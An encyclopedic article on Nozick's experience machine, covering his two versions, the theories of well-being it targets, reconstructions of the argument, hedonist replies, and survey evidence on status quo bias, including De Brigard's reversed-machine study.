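# The experience machine and surveys of who would plug in

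## Nozick's thought experiment and the theories it targets

The experience machine is a thought experiment about what makes a life good for the person who lives it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) described it in *The Experience Machine*, a short section of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a device that gives a person any experience they want while their body floats in a tank. The person doesn't know they are in the machine. Nozick asked readers whether they would "plug in", or choose to live in the machine, and he expected them to refuse. He argued that their refusal would show that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

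Many philosophers thought Nozick's thought experiment refuted hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes for that person. Few challenged this conclusion until about 2010, when survey results began to complicate it.

### Two versions of the machine

Nozick introduced the experience machine while discussing how we should treat animals. He had asked whether utilitarianism, the moral theory that tells us to maximise total happiness, is adequate at least for animals, and he thought it was not. That raised the question of what matters besides an animal's feelings. The same question arises for people, and he used the machine to illustrate it. He ends the section by returning to animals, arguing that we cannot reasonably claim that only their feelings limit what we may do to them until we know what matters to people beyond their experiences, and know that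 it does not apply to animals. In *What we learn from the experience machine*, Feldman (2011) says the four-paragraph passage looks like a speculative digression from the main argument of Nozick's book.

Nozick returned to the experience machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), this time as part of a discussion of happiness. He kept the basic set-up but changed several details.

| | *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) | *The Examined Life* (1989) |
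|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | "Superduper neuropsychologists" | Friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy |
| What it offers | Any experience you want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend | Any experience or sequence of experiences, such as writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, or loving someone who loves you back |
| How you choose | From a library that businesses compile by researching many people's lives | From a library based on biographies, with an optional random device for those who want uncertainty |
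| For how long | For life, in blocks of two years, with ten minutes or ten hours outside the tank to choose the next block | For the rest of your life |
| What you know inside | You think it is all really happening | You do not remember having entered |
| Other people | They can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out | They have the same option, so you need not refuse in order to help them |

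In the 1974 version, Nozick asks whether to plug in "for life", with a break every two years to choose the next experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mistakenly describes the whole stay as lasting two years. The 1989 version improves on the first by dropping the breaks. A reader of the first version can object to waking in a tank every two years and learning that none of it happened, which has nothing to do with whether experiences are all that matters.

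Nozick also made his question more precise. In 1974 he asked what else can "matter to us". In 1989 he called the choice a question of value, and asked whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016), a review of the debate, reports Feldman's doubt that the 1974 passage is about well-being at all, because it is almost entirely about what people want and care about. Feldman is right about the wording, but Bramble answers that the later book makes Nozick's intention clear enough, and the argument philosophers now discuss is in any case closer to the 1989 text.

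### Nozick's reasons for refusing

Nozick gave three reasons for not plugging into the machine. One is that we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. He added that we sometimes want the feeling only because we already want to do the thing itself. For example, a person who longs for the feeling of finishing a novel usually wants to write one.

Nozick also argued that we want to be a certain sort of person. He thought that no amount of evidence could settle whether someone who has spent decades in the tank is brave, kind or witty, because the question has no answer. He called such a person an "indeterminate blob" and plugging in "a kind of suicide". This is the most vivid of his three reasons and probably the weakest. A sleeping person is still kind or unkind, and Nozick does not explain why the same isn't true of someone in the tank.

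His third reason is that the machine limits us to a world no deeper than what people can construct, while many people want to stay open to contact with something deeper. Nozick thought this explained why arguments over psychoactive drugs are so heated: some people see the drugs as small experience machines, and others see them as a way to reach that deeper reality.

Nozick imagined further machines that address each of these reasons, to find out whether we would then be satisfied. If the trouble is that we want to be a certain way, a transformation machine could turn you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, as long as you remain you. You could become brave and witty before plugging in. Nozick wrote that surely nobody would do that, so something matters besides our experiences and what we are like. The trouble might instead be a mismatch between the two, as when a timid person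 enjoys a hero's adventures. Nozick considered limiting the experience machine to experiences that are possible for the sort of person inside it, but he thought this would not help either.

To address the remaining wish, to make a difference in the world, Nozick offered a result machine, which produces any result you would have produced and adds your share to any joint effort. The novel now exists and the friend gets help, but you did none of it. He did not argue at length that we would turn this machine down. He wrote that what disturbs us about all of these machines is "their living of our lives for us". He suggested that perhaps we want to actively live our own lives in contact with reality, meaning that our experiences are of real events, people and achievements.

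Nozick qualified his conclusion with "perhaps", appropriately, because the argument proceeds by elimination and would not persuade a reader who would happily use the transformation machine and then enter the experience machine. In a footnote, he conceded that some people would not use the transformation machine at all, because it seems like cheating. He was unsure they were right, since after a single use the new you would still face obstacles, and a talent from the machine is no less earned than one from genes and a good childhood. Unlimited use worried him more because it might leave nothing to strive for.

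The 1989 text adds a case without a machine, in which your children live very satisfying lives that rest on deceptions they never detect. Critics and friends only pretend to admire their art, a seemingly faithful partner has secret affairs, and their own apparently loving children detest them. Nozick thought few of us would call that a wonderful life. He concluded, more firmly than in 1974, that we value an actual connection with reality. Having true beliefs is only part of that connection, because we also want to explore the world, respond to it, change it and share it with others. He imagined everyone you care about floating in the same tank, each experiencing a matching part of one shared illusion, and found this less objectionable than solitary delusion but still objectionable.

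### The theories at stake

Philosophers use "well-being" and "prudential value" to mean how good a life is for the person who lives it. They distinguish this from other kinds of value, such as moral value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good while it remains an open question whether giving is good for the giver. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) gives the example of pleasure at another person's misfortune, which may be reprehensible and still make life better for whoever feels it. The distinction matters for the experience machine because a reader can find plugging in selfish, or a little contemptible, and still believe that it would be good for the person who does it.

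Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. In the simplest version of this view, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, a pleasure adds more to a life the longer it lasts and the more intense it is.

Hedonism is the best-known of the mental state theories, which hold that only a person's experiences affect their well-being but differ over which experiences count. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, borrows the philosopher James Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who went without pain medication in his final illness because it dulled his thoughts. Anyone who thinks this was the better choice for Freud has given up simple hedonism, but can still hold a mental state theory, since thinking clearly is also a state of mind. Critics of hedonism had traditionally argued this way, proposing other kinds of consciousness that are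 valuable. Nozick's objection applies to every mental state theory at once, which Hawkins says is why it became famous.

According to mental state theories, an outside event such as winning a Nobel Prize can make a life better, but only through its effect on the winner's experience.

On other theories, well-being depends on more than a person's mental states. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into hedonistic, desire-satisfaction and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes this division, which is now standard, and disputes it. On a desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what they want, and believing that they have it is not enough. On an objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

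These views disagree about a case that Hawkins cites from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, in which a woman is happy with her partner and does not know that the partner is unfaithful. Suppose that she never finds out and that the affair never affects her experience. Hedonists and all other mental state theorists must hold that the affair does not reduce her well-being. Desire-satisfaction theorists will disagree if the woman wants a faithful partner and not merely the feeling of having one. If she does not care what her partner does as long as she never hears of it, they no longer have grounds to say that the affair makes her worse off. An objective list theorist who counts knowledge as a good can still say that she lacks something worth having.

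The experience machine extends this case to a whole life. Almost everything the person believes about their circumstances is false, but their experiences are as good as possible. Hawkins observes that if only experiences count, life in the machine must be the best life available, or at least the most reliable way to get such a life. The other two theories allow a different answer. Someone who wants to write a great novel wants an actual novel, which they can't write in the tank. A person in the tank also lacks real friends and real knowledge.

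For this reason many philosophers have treated the machine as an argument for moving from hedonism to a desire-satisfaction theory. Nozick did not want that result. He wrote in 1989 that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. In his view, the machine's fault is not simply that it fails to give us what we desire. Bramble supports this objection by considering the minority who would gladly plug in. If they have no wish for contact with reality, a desire-satisfaction theorist must recommend the machine to them, yet Bramble's reaction is that they are making a mistake. A desire-satisfaction theorist can accept the recommendation, but readers who share Bramble's reaction should count the machine against both theories.

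### What the reader must set aside

Nozick wanted to know whether anything matters to us besides our inner feelings. If someone refuses to enter the tank for an unrelated reason, the refusal doesn't answer that question and is not evidence for or against mental state theories. Nozick therefore asked readers to accept many assumptions meant to rule out such reasons.

The thought experiment assumes that the machine works. Silverstein repeats Sumner's list of worries about it: a power failure, sadistic operators, and zealots who overrun the building. A sensible hedonist would avoid an unreliable machine too, so a refusal based on these fears is no evidence against hedonism. Silverstein proposes letting people try the machine before they commit, and having it supply enough misery to keep the pleasures from becoming dull.

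For a similar reason, Nozick stipulates that people in the machine forget they are in it. A person who knew that the applause was fake might enjoy it less, and then a hedonist too could advise against entering. Nozick also discounts the dread a person might feel between deciding and plugging in, because a few bad moments matter little compared with a lifetime of bliss. Silverstein adds that this dread would show that we want more than artificial experiences.

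Duties to others are harder to exclude from the thought experiment. A mother might stay out for her children's sake while believing that the machine would be better for her, and we would learn nothing about her view of well-being from her refusal. Nozick dealt with this by letting everyone else plug in too. Hawkins doubts that this is enough. She would stay out because she wants to know what happens to the people she loves, and she is fairly sure she would want to know whether or not the knowledge was good for her. Being assured that they will all be fine would not satisfy that desire.

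Nozick also set aside, as separate questions, whether you can know that you are not already plugged in and whether the machine's experiences amount to a real world of their own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these questions have to be set aside because either one would prevent a comparison between life in the machine and life outside it. If no reality exists apart from our minds, contact with it cannot be valuable. If one exists but nobody can know it, nobody can tell which of two lives has more contact with it. Readers therefore need to assume that the everyday world exists and that we can know about it in the ordinary way.

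Nozick also ruled out comparisons with dire alternatives such as a life of torture. Hawkins's students often suggest that the machine might be a good option for a homeless orphan in a slum. A critic of hedonism can agree, since the critic denies only that machine life is best. Nozick also did not object to short visits, which might teach a person something or give pleasures that are acceptable in limited doses.

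Nozick also asked convinced hedonists who say they would plug in to notice whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they then changed their minds because of their theory. This request is reasonable, but he did not ask readers who refuse to examine their own first impulse, which might be just squeamishness about tanks and electrodes.

Readers may not be able to accept everything the scenario stipulates. They may keep worrying that the machine will break, for example, which philosophers call imaginative resistance. In *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, Hewitt (2010) argues that intuitions do not always respond to stipulation. She proposes adding concrete details that would make a worry irrelevant, instead of merely stipulating that it is irrelevant.

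### How the case became a standard refutation

Silverstein points to a comparable thought experiment in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, which J. J. C. Smart and Bernard Williams published a year before Nozick's appeared. But Nozick's version was the one that lasted, and it gained wide acceptance with surprisingly little argument. In *What Does Nozick's Experience Machine Argument Really Prove?*, Rivera-López (1998) remarked that philosophers had hardly discussed it, as far as he knew, and widely saw it as conclusive, or at least as convincing enough to refute the kinds of utilitarianism that count only mental states. Two years later Silverstein named Griffin, Sumner, David Brink and Stephen Darwall among the prominent philosophers who took it as the definitive response to hedonism. He found that it was often the only argument against classical hedonism in anthologies of moral philosophy,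 and he knew of no hedonist who had yet made a determined reply.

The fullest record of this consensus is in Dan Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). In a note, he lists 28 entries, published between 1980 and 2011, whose authors "stated or implied" that the case is a knockdown refutation of hedonism or of mental state theories generally, and he calls them "just a sample". The list includes Peter Railton, Shelly Kagan and Thomas Hurka. The count is an imprecise measure of support because it includes Nozick himself, counts Valerie Tiberius twice, once with a co-author, and relies partly on Weijers's interpretation of what authors implied. It also includes Fred Feldman, although he has defended a modified hedonism on which pleasures count for more when a person takes them in something true. Because Weijers was collecting examples of people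 who held this view, his list doesn't show how many philosophers disagreed.

It does fit what others saw. As late as 2016, Bramble described papers, conferences and lectures that began by dismissing hedonism with Nozick's objection and then turned to "more interesting matters". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dismissing hedonism this quickly is methodologically unsound.

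## From refusing the machine to a claim about what is good for us

Philosophers often cite the experience machine but, as Bramble complains, rarely write out the argument carefully. Hedonism is a claim about what is good for people, not about what they choose, so arguing against it from their refusal to plug in takes several premises. Surveys can test only some of those premises.

### Two forms of the argument

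The simplest form is a deduction:

1. Most people would refuse to plug in.
2. They would refuse because they value contact with reality for its own sake.
3. If most people value something for its own sake, it is good for them in itself.
4. So contact with reality is good for people in itself, and hedonism is false.

Lorenzo Buscicchi, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the machine, rejects deducing what is good for people from what they value, because what most people prefer does not by itself establish what anyone ought to value.

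Silverstein finds the same gap in Nozick's own wording, because "matter" has two meanings. Something can matter to us in the sense that we care about it, as when it matters to someone whether it rains today, or in the sense that our well-being depends on it. Nozick observes that we care about more than how our lives feel, infers that more than this matters, and concludes that there is more to a good life than feeling happy. The conclusion follows only if "matters" has the second meaning, but his observation supports only the first.

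Silverstein doubts that any rule could tie desires to well-being tightly enough to close the gap. Nearly everyone wants to be rich, yet people live well without wealth. A defender of the argument can reply that we want money for what it buys, and that the rule covers only things we want for their own sake. Silverstein therefore imagines that tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes almost everyone crave smoking for its own sake. The smokers get no pleasure from it, neglect everything else, and turn down a cure. By the rule, smoking would be good for them, which is hard to believe. This is a good counterexample to the rule, but we learn less from it about reality in particular, because the craving has an obviously bad source and nobody has yet shown that the wish for real friends does too.

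Buscicchi thinks the argument is more convincing as an inference to the best explanation:

1. Most people would refuse to plug in.
2. The best explanation is that they value contact with reality for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of why so many people value it for its own sake is that it is good for them in itself.
4. So contact with reality is probably good for people in itself, and hedonism is probably false.

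The cigarette case doesn't undermine this argument, because the chemical explains the craving better than any value in smoking would. But the argument now fails if someone finds a better explanation of the refusals. One rival explanation, status quo bias, has attracted special attention. It is an unwarranted preference for an option because it is the present state of affairs.

Surveys provide direct evidence of how many people refuse. When Weijers gave participants Nozick's 1974 scenario, 84% preferred reality, and 71% did so in a shorter version that Hindriks and Douven tested in 2018. Surveys can also provide evidence about why people refuse, since researchers can change one feature of the scenario and see whether the answers change. But no survey can establish that what people value for its own sake is good for them. Even if everyone refused for the sake of reality, a hedonist could still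 hold that they were wrong about their own good. Evidence about how people came to value reality might make that reply more or less plausible, but it wouldn't settle the matter.

Bramble reconstructs the argument without mentioning choices. In his version, if hedonism were true, plugging in would be best for a person, but it would not be best, so hedonism is false. He thinks Nozick asks whether we would plug in only to make it vivid that plugging in would not be best. The argument would then stand even if everyone who refused did so out of fear of wires, as long as plugging in still seemed not to be best.

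This protects the argument from some unfavourable survey results, but it also removes much of its evidence. If 84% of participants prefer to stay out, we still don't know how many of them think life in the machine would be worse for them. Bramble says that most people do think it would be worse when they ask themselves directly, but he gives no figures. He also accepts that whatever distorts the choice, such as fear or disgust, might distort this judgement too.

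### Four questions that people run together

Discussions of the machine often treat these questions as if they were one:

- Would you plug in?
- Should you plug in, all things considered?
- Would life in the machine be better for you?
- Do you value contact with reality for its own sake?

Hedonism, as a theory of well-being, implies an answer only to the question of what would be better for you. People can answer the other questions in almost any combination without contradicting themselves.

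| | Would plug in | Should plug in | Better for them | Values reality for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a horror of electrodes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A utilitarian who campaigns for the machine | No | No | Yes | No |
| A scientist who puts truth above her own happiness | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A man in constant pain who prizes real friendship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The person who fears electrodes is like someone who avoids the dentist despite knowing that a visit would do them good. Buscicchi's example is the utilitarian, who wants to maximise everyone's happiness and so should stay out and persuade others to enter, because two blissful lives add more happiness than one. The scientist is a hedonist about well-being, but she cares about some things more than her own well-being. Hawkins suspects that much human curiosity is like this, since people often want to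 know things that it is not good for them to know.

All three people who refuse agree with hedonists about well-being. The man who plugs in does not, because he thinks real friendship is good for him in itself, though not good enough to outweigh decades of agony. His position is coherent because a person can deny that machine life is the best life and still rank it above many lives people actually lead.

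Bramble, for example, answers the question of what he wants differently from the question of what is good for a person. He defends hedonism and doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake, yet he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for a person.

Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being*, uses a case without illusion to separate what people would choose from what is good for them. Someone offers you an extremely happy and productive life, which would also make other people happier, on condition that you leave your home, family and friends and never see them again. Kawall expects most people to refuse. If he is right, people turn down happier lives for reasons unrelated to whether those lives are real. A critic of hedonism could answer that losing your family is bad for you even if you end up happier, so this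 refusal also counts against hedonism. But the refusal would then support the value of particular attachments, not Nozick's conclusion about contact with reality.

Asking people why they refuse may not show whether their refusal counts against hedonism. A participant might answer that she wants to know how things really are, but her answer counts against hedonism only if her desire concerns her own well-being. Hawkins argues that we cannot sort self-interested desires from other desires without already having a theory of well-being, which is what the experience machine argument was supposed to help us choose.

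Silverstein has a similar worry about values. A life in a tank may strike us as ugly, or as unworthy of a human being because it develops none of our capacities, and we may mistake these faults for harm to the person living it. Griffin, one of the philosophers who use the machine against hedonism, insisted that he preferred reality because it would make his life better for him, not nobler or more beautiful. Silverstein replies, correctly, that Griffin gives no argument for this, but Silverstein hasn't shown that Griffin was mistaken about his own reasons either. Hawkins recommends dropping the choice of whether to plug in and asking people to compare two finished lives that felt exactly the same.

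### How hedonists explain the refusal

A hedonist who thinks most people are wrong to refuse the machine should explain why so many make the same mistake. Silverstein builds his explanation from two older ideas. The first, from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, is that pleasure shapes our desires through conditioning. For example, a student takes up philosophy because she enjoys it, and the enjoyment strengthens her desire until she wants to study it for its own sake. She would then continue for some time even if she stopped enjoying it.

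The other idea is Henry Sidgwick's "paradox of hedonism", that people who aim only at their own pleasure tend to get less of it. Experience therefore strengthens our desires for things like friendship and independence, and weakens the desire for pleasure alone. We also learn repeatedly that deception ends in suffering, so we come to want the truth for its own sake.

On this account, we refuse the machine because we formed our desires in a world where deception can hurt us and aiming directly at happiness doesn't work. Neither is true in the machine, so those desires are a poor guide to whether we should plug in. In the philosopher Roger Crisp's evolutionary version, as Bramble summarises it, early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about accomplishment for its own sake became better hunters, which brought them more food and higher status.

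Buscicchi objects that Silverstein needs psychological hedonism, the view that only pleasure motivates us, and that the refusals are a counterexample to it, since most people turn down the offer of more pleasure. The objection doesn't apply to Silverstein's view, which is that pleasure helps to form our desires, not that we desire only pleasure. His account predicts that people will turn pleasure down. He adds in a footnote that pleasure need not be the only source of our desires, as long as it is a major one.

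A better objection is that we can't tell whether the object of a desire is valuable from how the desire arose. A child may learn arithmetic because her teacher hands out sweets, but that doesn't make her sums any less correct. Similarly, we could have learned to want contact with reality because it brought us pleasure, and such contact could still be good for us in itself. Silverstein has shown that hedonists can explain the refusals, which weakens the inference to the best explanation, but he hasn't shown that the refusals are mistaken.

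He goes further and argues that his account supports hedonism. All our desires point back to happiness, he says, and the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself. This argument is much less convincing. It depends on the claim about *all* our desires, which he treats in a footnote as dispensable. Conditioning also explains the pattern without any claim about value. And if desires are too unreliable to count against hedonism, it is hard to see how they can count so strongly in its favour.

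Bramble raises three problems for explanations of this kind. Their defenders have not explained how wanting contact with reality leads someone to judge that it is good for people in general, including strangers. They have not said which judgements about well-being we can still trust. They also have trouble explaining people like Bramble, who report making the judgement without having the desire that is supposed to produce it. The second problem seems the most serious, because learning and natural selection presumably shaped our attitudes to pleasure and pain as well. A hedonist who dismisses every judgement with such a history would have no judgements left to support hedonism.

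Hewitt relies less on any one explanation of the judgements. As Buscicchi summarises her argument, thought experiments prompt quick judgements whose sources we cannot see and may not find even by thinking harder. Someone who says she refused "because it wouldn't be real" may be guessing at her reasons. Hewitt also argues that hedonists may have good reason to treat things other than pleasure as ends in themselves, because doing so may be the best way to get pleasure in the actual world. If so, people who had absorbed the practical lessons of hedonism would have intuitions that seem anti-hedonist but are poor evidence against hedonism.

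The reply to Hewitt is that an intuition can be reliable even if we cannot see where it comes from. We cannot see where our conviction that agony is bad for us comes from either, and nobody proposes to discard it. To discount the refusals, a hedonist needs evidence that some particular irrelevant factor produces them. Buscicchi asks for such evidence when he considers whether people refuse in order to avoid displeasure. He finds it plausible that some do, since the thought of plugging in is distressing and Nozick's request to ignore the distress may not work. But without data, he regards the claim that this decides most people's answers as speculation. Hewitt proposes adding concrete details to the scenario and suggests that people may then feel less negative about the machine, which is easier to test.

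### Whether a hedonist has to recommend the machine

Hedonists can also agree that plugging in would not be best for a person but deny that their theory implies otherwise. Feldman's modified hedonism allows this because it counts pleasures taken in true things for more. Bramble also considers whether the machine would be unable to supply some pleasures. The pleasure of acting freely might require real freedom, but the machine could improve a person's apparent options and leave the choosing to them. The pleasures of love might depend on subtleties of face and gesture that simulated companions lack. Buscicchi replies that this contradicts Nozick's stipulation that the machine provides the experience of loving and being loved. Bramble admits that the missing pleasures would also have to be so valuable that nothing else in the machine could make up for them.

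A more radical suggestion is that nobody survives plugging in. The machine has to make you forget that you chose it. Bramble asks whether erasing that memory might break the continuity of your mind, so that your consciousness ends and someone else's replaces it. A hedonist could then refuse the machine, because plugging in would mean dying for someone else's pleasure. Buscicchi presents this as Bramble's own position, but Bramble goes on to answer it with the case of someone who is plugged in by others while asleep. That person has no decision to forget, and it still seems that the machine would not be best for them.

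The philosopher Christopher Belshaw raises a harder version of this objection in *What's wrong with the experience machine?* (2014), in a passage Buscicchi quotes. "You are, as you know, nothing special," Belshaw writes, so you would find it odd to be racing up mountains or rivalling Proust. To make such experiences convincing, the machine would have to change much more than one memory, and the person who enjoyed them might no longer be you. Bramble's sleeper doesn't answer this objection, because the sleeper would also be surprised to wake up as a great novelist.

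Buscicchi replies that Nozick's scenario implies that the same person survives, so anyone who doubts this is showing imaginative resistance. That is fair unless Belshaw is right that survival conflicts with having convincing experiences, in which case stipulating both does not make them compatible. A simpler answer is to imagine a more modest simulation. Giving a struggling writer the experience of a somewhat better career and warmer friends would take little tampering with her mind. If that life were more pleasant than her real one, hedonists would still have to say that it was better for her, and the critic could ask whether it is.

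### People who want to plug in

Bramble objects that desire-satisfaction theories recommend the machine to people with no wish for contact with reality. Such people would be unusual. Some participants in every survey are willing to enter, but they need not be indifferent to reality. A woman may want real friends and want bliss more, in which case a desire-satisfaction theorist can say that she gives up one thing she wants to get another. The difficult case is someone whose desires all concern her own experiences. For her, as Buscicchi notes, the theory becomes indistinguishable from a mental state theory.

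A desire-satisfaction theorist might reply that someone who wants a life in the machine would want contact with reality if she understood her situation better. Bramble doubts that this helps, because such a person seems to be making a mistake even if she fully understands what she wants and what she would want under ideal conditions. Desire-satisfaction theorists can still accept that the machine is best for her, but then they can't easily cite intuitions about the machine against hedonists.

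Critics of hedonism could drop the appeal to intuition and argue only that most people want contact with reality, so a life without it would be worse for them. But that assumes that well-being depends on getting what we want, which hedonists deny. Bramble reports that the philosopher Harriet Baber made this objection to Nozick. It does not apply to Nozick, who refused to make desire the standard, but it does apply to a desire-satisfaction theorist who argues this way.

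The strength of the objection depends on how many people share Bramble's reaction to the person who willingly enters the machine. He describes it as what "we tend to feel" but cites no survey. Readers who think that people are the best judges of their own good may not share it.

### Experience as a condition of benefit

Hawkins shows that rejecting the view that only experience matters does not settle whether something can benefit or harm us without affecting our experience. Griffin introduced the term "experience requirement" for a condition that desire-satisfaction theorists drop, and philosophers have since used the term in two ways. Some use it to mean that a good life must include good experiences. Others use it to mean that nothing affects a person's well-being unless it enters that person's experience, which is the use Hawkins recommends.

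Suppose a novelist hopes her book will help someone, and it helps a stranger, but she never finds out. On a simple desire-satisfaction theory, her life has gone better because she got what she wanted. Sumner would disagree, because he holds that well-being is authentic happiness, meaning happiness that does not rest on false information or on values that are not really the person's own. Hawkins points out that, on this view, people can be worse off than they think but never better off. Helping the stranger therefore does not make the novelist better off. But a deception she never discovers could make her worse off, so Sumner does not accept the experience requirement in the sense Hawkins recommends.

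Hawkins describes, but does not defend, another view that she calls the conditional value thesis. It holds that events in the world are themselves good or bad for us, but only if we know about them. Once the novelist learns of her book's success, the success itself benefits her, not merely her pleasure at the news. In the experience machine there would be no book and no reader, so she would have no success to know about. Someone who holds this view can therefore say that the machine deprives the novelist of something good and still accept that nothing benefits us unless it reaches our experience.

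The experience requirement supports hedonism less than it seems to. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble argues that the right reason to be a hedonist is that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's experience feels. Many people find this plausible, and in his review of the debate he says that the step from this requirement to hedonism seems relatively small. But the requirement only limits which things can benefit us, and hedonists also need the claim that the benefit consists only of pleasure. Suppose a novelist's real success changes how her life feels. A critic can accept that it had to do this to benefit her and still hold that she gained more than the feeling.

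## Reversing the starting point to test for status quo bias

People may refuse to plug into Nozick's machine because they value contact with reality, or because they prefer whatever life they already have. His version can't separate these explanations, because the real life is also the present one. Several philosophers have therefore reversed the case, so that people learn they are already in the machine and decide whether to leave. Someone who wants to keep their present life would then choose to stay in the machine.

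### Status quo bias in ordinary decisions

The suspicion that people simply prefer what they have comes from research on everyday choices, some of which *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews. In one experiment, students filled in a questionnaire and received either a decorated mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar, chosen at random, as payment. They could then swap by raising a card marked "Trade". Because the gifts were random, about half of the students should have wanted to swap, but about 90% kept what they had.

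The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found a similar effect when they asked people how they would invest an imaginary inheritance. Some participants were given four investments to choose from. Others were also told that much of the money was already in one of the four and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Participants were much more likely to choose an investment when they already held it.

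Researchers asked two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep theirs, and only 5.8% chose the other group's. The groups may have had different needs, but it seems unlikely that this alone explains why most customers in each group preferred the service they already had.

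Preferring what you have can be sensible, as when a student has grown fond of the mug in a few minutes. Bostrom and Ord therefore count a preference for the status quo as a bias only when it is inappropriate. They can mostly ignore fondness because they are interested in ethical judgements about which consequences are better overall, and a judge's fondness for the present state of affairs shouldn't decide those. But Nozick's question concerns what is good for the person choosing, and that person's attachments may be part of the answer. So choices that change with the starting point aren't necessarily irrational.

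Researchers also disagree about why people favour the status quo. A common explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they said the safe programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% did. Entering the machine means losing real friends to gain bliss, and leaving it means losing a familiar life to gain reality, so people who give losses more weight may decide to stay where they are in either case.

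Gal (2006) argues in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* that a tendency to stick with the status quo is enough to explain such findings. Another possibility is omission bias, in which people prefer a worse outcome from doing nothing to a better one they would have to bring about. Reversing the starting point cannot show which explanation is right, because whichever life people start in is both the life they stand to lose and the one they keep by doing nothing.

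### From the reversal test to a reversed machine

Bostrom and Ord developed their test for a debate about raising human intelligence. Suppose someone thinks that making people more intelligent would have bad consequences overall. We then ask whether making people less intelligent would be better. If they reject that too, they must think the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one. Anyone who opposes both changes therefore needs to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

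A preference for the status quo is sometimes justified. The metric system may be better than American units, but switching might cost more than it is worth. A change might also carry a small chance of disaster. Bostrom and Ord add that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wider range of values is more likely to contain a peak.

Bostrom and Ord offer a second version, the double reversal test. In it, a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Bostrom and Ord think we should obviously use the therapy. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear from the water, and if we do nothing, everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the accident. It would be absurd to add more of the chemical to prevent this. But then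 it is hard to see why raising intelligence would have been bad before the accident.

The reversed experience machine is closer to this second test. The argument about peaks doesn't apply, because Nozick offers a choice between two lives, not a scale on which we could move a little either way. But we can take the option that people rejected, make it their present situation, and ask whether they want to leave.

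Philosophers reversed the starting point before this kind of test had a name. In 1994, Adam Kolber asked whether readers would get off an experience machine to which they were already connected. Buscicchi describes this choice as giving up a significant amount of pleasure. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, wrote a more detailed version. You wake in a white room in the year 2659 with a steel device on your head. A woman in a white coat explains that your present life is a machine program you chose about forty years ago. The company interrupts its clients every ten years to check that they are satisfied, and you have already chosen three times to continue. If you continue again, you will forget the interruption and return to your friends and projects.

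According to *Reversal test*, an article on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, Kolber and Greene independently suggested asking both Nozick's question and the reversed one, and both expected most people to answer no each time. Weighing reality against pleasure alone would not explain those answers, because someone who values reality more than the extra pleasure should want to leave the machine, and someone who values the pleasure more should be willing to enter it.

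Greene's version doesn't show that this other factor is a bias, though, because it gives people several decent reasons to continue, including their own three earlier decisions to do so and the company of everyone they seem to know.

### De Brigard's survey

Kolber and Greene guessed how people would answer. Felipe De Brigard surveyed undergraduates who had never studied philosophy and published the results in 2010 as *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*

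In *A Response to The Experience Machine*, Ross (2022) quotes the short scenario that the students read. On a Saturday morning, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses rings your doorbell. He apologises and explains that your brain has been connected by mistake to an experience machine meant for someone else. Everything you have experienced comes from a program designed to please you, and even the unpleasant parts, such as a long queue for concert tickets, were there to make later pleasures greater. You can stay connected, in which case you will forget the conversation, or go back to your real life.

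De Brigard tested three main versions, with 24 students in each. In the neutral version, the visitor says nothing about your real life. In the second, he says you are really a prisoner in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and in the third, that you are really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco. De Brigard later ran another neutral version, in which the visitor warns that real life would be completely different from the one you know.

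| What the visitor adds about real life | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain neutral) | 54% | 46% |
| You are in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| You are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| It is not at all like your life so far (second neutral) | 41% | 59% |

The Monaco result surprised people most. Half of the students chose to stay, although those who value contact with reality had a reason to leave, and those who value pleasure seemingly did too. The Chronicle of Higher Education remarked that participants did not necessarily prefer reality even when their real selves were more successful. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been experiencing, real or virtual, and that this reluctance could also explain why people refuse Nozick's machine. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about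 Thought Experiments*, likewise argued that status quo bias best explains that refusal.

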